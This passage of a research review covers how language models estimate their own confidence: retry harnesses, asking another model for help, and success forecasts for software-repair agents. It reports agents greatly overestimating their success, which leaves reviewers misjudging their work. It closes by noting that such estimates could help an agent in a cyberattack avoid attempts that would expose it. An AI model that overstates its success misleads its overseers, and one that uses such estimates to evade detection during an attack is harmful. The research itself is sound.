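A system with only one model can respond to a low estimate by trying again. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models' stated confidence was related to their accuracy, but that the models didn't consistently reason for longer when they were less confident. The researchers therefore built a program around Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they call a metacognitive harness, to act on the model's confidence.

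The harness prompts the model to estimate its chance of solving the problem before it answers, and the chance that its answer is right afterward. A small classifier, fitted on 100 marked problems, uses the two estimates to decide whether to stop or try again, with a limit of four attempts. Each new attempt receives the earlier answers and the reasons the model gave why they might be wrong, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead the model to repeat a mistake.

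If there are several attempts, another call to the model chooses between them without seeing the confidence ratings. The ratings vary a lot between problems but very little between attempts at the same problem, so they help the system decide when to retry but are nearly useless for picking the best attempt.

The test covered 1,859 problems in science, programming and reasoning about images. The last column shows each method's extra cost per additional right answer, compared with a single attempt.

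| Method | Accuracy | Cost per problem | Cost per additional right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | $0.29 | |
| Critique and revise | 52.4% | $0.45 | $4 |
| Combine four attempts | 53.7% | $1.42 | $21 |
| Harness | 56.9% | $0.78 | $6 |

The harness was much better value than always making four attempts. Critique and revision added fewer right answers than the harness, but each cost less. Switching from critique and revision to the harness costs about $7 per further right answer, so the harness is worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than that.

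It is less clear how much of the gain comes from confidence. In a separate test on 100 problems, the harness got 47% right, compared with 45.7% for a version that made the same number of attempts but chose at random when to retry. That 1.3-point difference could easily be chance. The retries did go mainly to problems with low initial confidence, where accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. On high-confidence problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

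The method may also not work for other models. Cao and colleagues checked whether each model's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones and were reasonably calibrated, and only Sonnet 4.6 passed every check.

### Asking for help

A component can also decide when a model should consult another one. For this to pay off, the help has to repair more answers than it spoils. If a share w of the flagged answers are wrong, and help repairs a share r of those and spoils a share h of the right ones, accuracy on the flagged questions changes by

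wr − (1 − w)h.

If 80% of the flagged answers are wrong, help improves accuracy as long as its chance of spoiling a right answer is less than four times its chance of repairing a wrong one. If only half are wrong, help has to be more likely to repair a wrong answer than to spoil a right one.

*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) tested such a system on mathematics problems, with a "student" model that can ask a "teacher" model for help. The student pauses during its reasoning and drafts several questions. A small neural network reads the student's hidden state before and after each draft and predicts how likely the student is to reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 60% or less, the teacher answers the most promising question, and the student rewrites its last step. In the more selective version, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that scores reasoning steps also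 helps choose when to check.

This version was fairly good at finding errors. About 51% of the cases it flagged would have ended in a wrong answer, compared with less than a quarter of all cases. But the help changed accuracy on the flagged cases by only 0.2 points. It raised accuracy by 19 points in the 28 cases where the student had been wrong in all five earlier attempts, but lowered it by 14 points in the 135 cases where the student had been right in all five. Being asked to reconsider seems to have led the student to abandon right answers.

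In most of these experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student, so it had no extra knowledge. A larger teacher helped the smallest student slightly, but only when the student asked selectively. When Luo and colleagues had the student ask at fixed intervals, it did worse with the larger teacher than with the copy. Abstaining requires only that the component recognise likely errors, while retrying and asking for help also require a way to produce better answers.

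### Switching to slower deliberation

A system could use several signals, instead of one probability, to decide whether to spend more effort. Sethi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed five for groups of language models: emotional response, correctness, similarity to past experience, conflicting information and the importance of the problem. *Implementation of a Metacognition Framework for Self-Awareness and Self-Regulation* (Courchaine, Sethi and Qiu, 2026) describes a working version built with the small open-weight model Llama 3.2.

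Each copy of the model rates the question from 0 to 100 on each of the five scales. If the combined ratings cross set thresholds, the system switches from a quick answer to a slower procedure in which the copies take turns as expert, critic, evaluator and synthesiser. The slower procedure can stop early, for example once confidence exceeds 85% in consecutive steps.

Including importance makes sense because it corresponds to c in the abstention rule. A system should deliberate longer over a drug dose than over a film, even if it is equally sure of both. Correctness, familiarity and conflict are all evidence about p, and a developer could combine them into one calibrated probability. It is less obvious what the emotional rating would add.

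Courchaine and colleagues demonstrated the system on three questions but did not test whether deliberation made its answers more accurate. It quickly answered a question about the capital of California and deliberated over the other two, which asked how a mathematical algorithm works and whether people use only 10% of their brains. The ratings are also the model's self-reports, so they can be as miscalibrated as any other stated confidence.

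### Tasks with many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by searching files, running programs and reacting to the results. When a system estimates an agent's chance of success at the start of such a task, a small error in the probability per step becomes a large error over the whole task. If an agent has a 98% chance of completing each of 50 steps, independently of the others, it finishes the task 36% of the time. An estimator that puts the chance at 99% per step would predict 61%.

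*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models estimate success on 100 repairs to real software projects. A separate copy of the same model made each estimate and could inspect the files but not run code. The table compares the share of successful repairs with the average estimate made after the agent had finished.

| Model | Actual success | Estimated success | AUROC before work | AUROC after work |
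|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although the differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer, who then pays less attention to how hard the task was. For single answers, seeing the answer usually improves the estimate.

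Estimates made during the work were not much better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. Stopping work whenever confidence dropped would therefore have ended many repairs that went on to succeed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. If a company accepted every repair rated 70% or higher, it would accept 72% of the failed repairs after an ordinary review and 45% after a search for bugs. The search cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so the cheaper ordinary review with Platt scaling gave better calibration. For Claude and Gemini, it lowered the estimates more for bad repairs, which suggests the reviewer found real faults, but this difference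 could be due to chance.

Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new estimate after every action on 500 similar but generally easier tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. This may differ from the Claude Opus 4.5 result because the working model judged itself here, but the models and tasks also differed. Only four of the ten models predicted success significantly better at the end than at the start. Models that reason before acting did no better than the others.

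An agent also needs a different threshold at each stage. If success is worth V, failure does no harm beyond the wasted work, and the remaining work uses resources worth r, continuing is worthwhile when p is above r / V. Suppose success is worth 10 units and the whole task uses resources worth 4. Starting is worthwhile only if p is above 40%. Once the agent has used 3 of the 4 units, it should continue if p is above 10%, so even Claude's low average of 17% would not justify stopping. To apply this rule, the agent needs to forecast both the remaining work and the chance of success, as ZIP-RC does for single answers.

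If failure does damage, such as deleting a customer's data, the threshold is higher and can rise as the agent gets closer to the dangerous step. The agent then needs a new estimate just before that step, even if it was confident at the start. Barkan and colleagues point out that the same ability would help an agent carrying out a cyberattack, because it could avoid the attempts most likely to fail and expose it.
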